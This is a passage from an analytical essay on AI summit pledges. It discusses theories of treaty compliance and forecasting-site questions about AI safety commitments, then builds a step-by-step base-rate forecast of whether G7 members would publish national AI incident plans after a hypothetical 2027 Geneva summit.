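If the Geneva pledges are as shallow as those made at earlier summits, governments should keep them about as often, whether or not the summit changes what they do. For such pledges, a forecaster can use the past compliance rate without knowing why it is high. The selection argument matters when someone applies a rate from easy pledges to a hard one, such as a binding limit on dangerous capabilities.

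Shallow agreements can be useful, and Downs and colleagues did not object to them. They also acknowledged that some deep agreements had lacked strong enforcement. The START treaty cut strategic nuclear warheads by about 40 percent, although they doubted that its depth could be judged fairly because the Soviet Union was collapsing. The American promise at Bonn to free oil prices was also deep, but it was part of an exchange in which a government that backed out risked losing what others had offered. Downs and colleagues counted such links between issues as a form of enforcement, so the Bonn case supports their argument more than it contradicts it.

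The AI pledges offer some support for the managerial school. Before the deadline for the Seoul frameworks, the British government's AI institute invited companies and researchers to a conference meant to speed up the frameworks' design, according to the AI Security Institute's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*. The school recommends this kind of technical help, but without a comparison group nobody can tell how many of the 12 frameworks the conference helped to produce. The school explains the American steel tariffs of 2018 less well, because a capable government imposed them deliberately while the standstill was still in force.

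Downs and colleagues conceded that showing that compliance figures may mislead does not prove that enforcement matters. In agreements where nobody gains by cheating, they wrote, "the argument fizzles". Some AI pledges are like this. When two safety institutes agree on a common way to test models, both lose if either departs from it. A promise to hold back a profitable model is different, because a rival that breaks it can take the market.

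Von Furstenberg's method is also difficult to apply to AI declarations because it requires numerical targets from many countries to estimate a normal amount of overpromising, and the declarations contain almost no numbers.

### Forecasting questions about AI summits

Forecasting websites have hosted a few questions about AI summit pledges, and several depend on terms that are open to interpretation. One, Metaculus' *Will top institutions participating in the UK's global AI Safety Summit*, was about whether those institutions would make "concrete and meaningful commitments to advance AI safety" at Bletchley Park. It drew 43 forecasters and resolved as No. Twenty-eight countries had agreed to support a research network and work together on AI risk, so the answer depended on what counted as concrete and meaningful.

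RyanBeck (2023), in *How many of the AI developers who published safety policies*, asked how many developers that had published policies before the Bletchley summit would express an intent to follow the G7's Hiroshima code before 2025. The possible answers ran from one to six, and the correct answer was one. When the question closed, Metaculus listed 15 forecasters and a 99 percent probability on that answer. This is weak evidence of foresight because almost no time remained for the answer to change. The OECD opened its reporting scheme for the code about five weeks later, so a later deadline might have produced a higher count.

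Both questions belong to Metaculus' *Effective Institutions Project* (2023), a series on influential institutions that runs until 2030. Metaculus' *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety*, a related question that is still open, requires participation by at least three G7 countries. The probability was 35 percent with 86 forecasters and 49 percent with 90. A forecaster could compare it with how quickly governments created the network of safety institutes, though the question does not measure follow-through on any existing pledge.

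A small market on Manifold, where users bet play money, gave a 56 percent chance that the Paris summit would weaken safety commitments. The answer to *Will the AI Safety summit in France of 2025 weaken AI* was Yes if there were at least as many cancelled or rejected commitments and proposals as new ones. It was also Yes if the summit produced no commitments, unless the most-read mainstream article about the summit covered work on existential risk in a positive or neutral way. One user objected that the number of commitments is a poor proxy for safety.

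The essay *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?* describes an attempt to write a forecasting question about whether AI companies would break their safety promises. Many of the promises were too vague for this. Google DeepMind's framework listed measures that "may" be applied, and Anthropic promised security that would make theft of its model weights "unlikely" without saying how unlikely.

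The essay's solution was to count only actions that follow words such as "will" or "commit to" and that a company must take before continuing development or deployment. A company would renege if it formally weakened such a promise or if credible evidence showed it had broken it. Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment in February 2026 would probably meet that definition, even though the Seoul text allows companies to revise their approach, so the answer depends on which definition is used.

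### A forecast for the 2027 Geneva summit

Suppose the governments at Geneva adopt this sentence: "Each of us will publish, by 30 June 2028, a national plan for responding to serious incidents involving advanced AI." No government has proposed it, but it resembles promises governments have made before.

For this forecast, a member keeps the pledge if, by the end of that day, an official website carries an adopted government plan that deals specifically with AI incidents and names the agency in charge. A draft, a speech or a general plan for cyberattacks does not count. A plan that predates the summit counts, because the forecast is about whether governments do what they promised, not whether the summit caused it. The forecast assumes that all eight G7 members, including the European Union, endorse the sentence.

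For one member picked at random, the 66 percent of cases that earned full marks from van Nieuwstadt and Goheen is a better starting point than the published Kananaskis average of 80 percent. That average includes half credit for partial compliance, which this event does not allow. All eight members earned full marks on four of the 20 pledges, or 20 percent. With so few pledges, a forecaster can use Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. This changes the figure for all eight to (4 + 1) ÷ (20 + 2), or 23 percent, and hardly changes the figure for one member.

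The next step is to adjust for how this pledge differs from the Kananaskis sample:

| Step | One member | All eight |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figure | 66% | 23% |
| Strong verb | 67% | 24% |
| AI as the subject | 71% | 27% |
| Stricter test | 61% | 19% |
| Deadline and monitor | 61% | 19% |

The strong verb in "will publish" justifies raising the base rate by only one point. Strongly worded G7 climate pledges scored just three points higher on compliance than weakly worded ones, and most pledges in the Kananaskis sample already had strong verbs.

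The two AI pledges at Kananaskis earned full marks in 12 of 16 cases, or 75 percent, nine percentage points above the average. Because that gap comes from only two pledges, the forecast uses about half of it.

The stricter test has the largest effect. Toronto analysts can add up many small actions to give full marks, but here a government must have a qualifying plan. In an illustration that applied the Toronto marks to five AI summit pledges, a strict reading reduced the number of pledges with full marks from four to three, a difference of 20 points.

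The deadline is no reason to adjust the base rate, because studies disagree about whether dates raise or lower compliance. The Partnership on AI's plan to track summit commitments is no reason to adjust it either, because naming an outside organisation has had no consistent effect on G7 compliance and the new tracker has no track record yet.

The figures for all eight members are derived from those for one, assuming that each step changes the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same factor in both columns. This assumption is made for convenience, since no data show how the adjustments affect unanimous compliance.

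The results can be compared with two other small records. By METR's count, 60 percent of the Seoul companies had published some kind of safety framework by December 2025, close to the 61 percent for one member. Governments also produced four of the five joint documents they promised on minerals, AI and energy, generative AI, AI risks, and thresholds, but officials wrote those together, whereas here each government has to write its own.

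A forecast for the United States should probably be lower. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes "the rejection of global governance" as part of the American message in New Delhi. A national incident plan does not require global governance, though, so a large reduction would be hard to justify. American reluctance also matters less for the joint forecast than it might seem, because whenever the United States fell short on a Kananaskis pledge, at least one other member did too. With the United States excluded, the number of pledges that every member kept would still be four in 20.

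These numbers are much less certain than they look in the table. The 160 Kananaskis marks are not independent, since members tend to all earn full marks on an easy pledge. If the marks were independent, all eight members would have fully kept about 4 percent of the pledges instead of 20 percent. Treating each pledge as one observation gives the 66 percent a standard error of six points and a range of roughly 54 to 78 percent. All eight members fully kept four of the 20 pledges, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 8 to 42 percent.

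Differences between summits add more uncertainty. Members earned full marks in 84 percent of cases for Apulia and 50 percent for Rio, so choosing another summit would change the starting figure by more than all the adjustments combined. A reasonable forecast for one member is therefore about 60 percent, though anything from 40 to 80 is defensible. For all eight members, it is about 20 percent, with a range from 5 to 40.

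Full compliance by every government at Geneva would be far less likely. None of the 13 scored Rio pledges got full compliance from every G20 member that analysts assessed, and the Geneva declaration could have four times as many signatories. All of these forecasts also assume that governments adopt the sentence, and the New Delhi Declaration contained nothing with a comparable deadline. If they did adopt it, a draft plan and an agency ready to run it would be better evidence of whether a particular government would comply than anything in the summit record.
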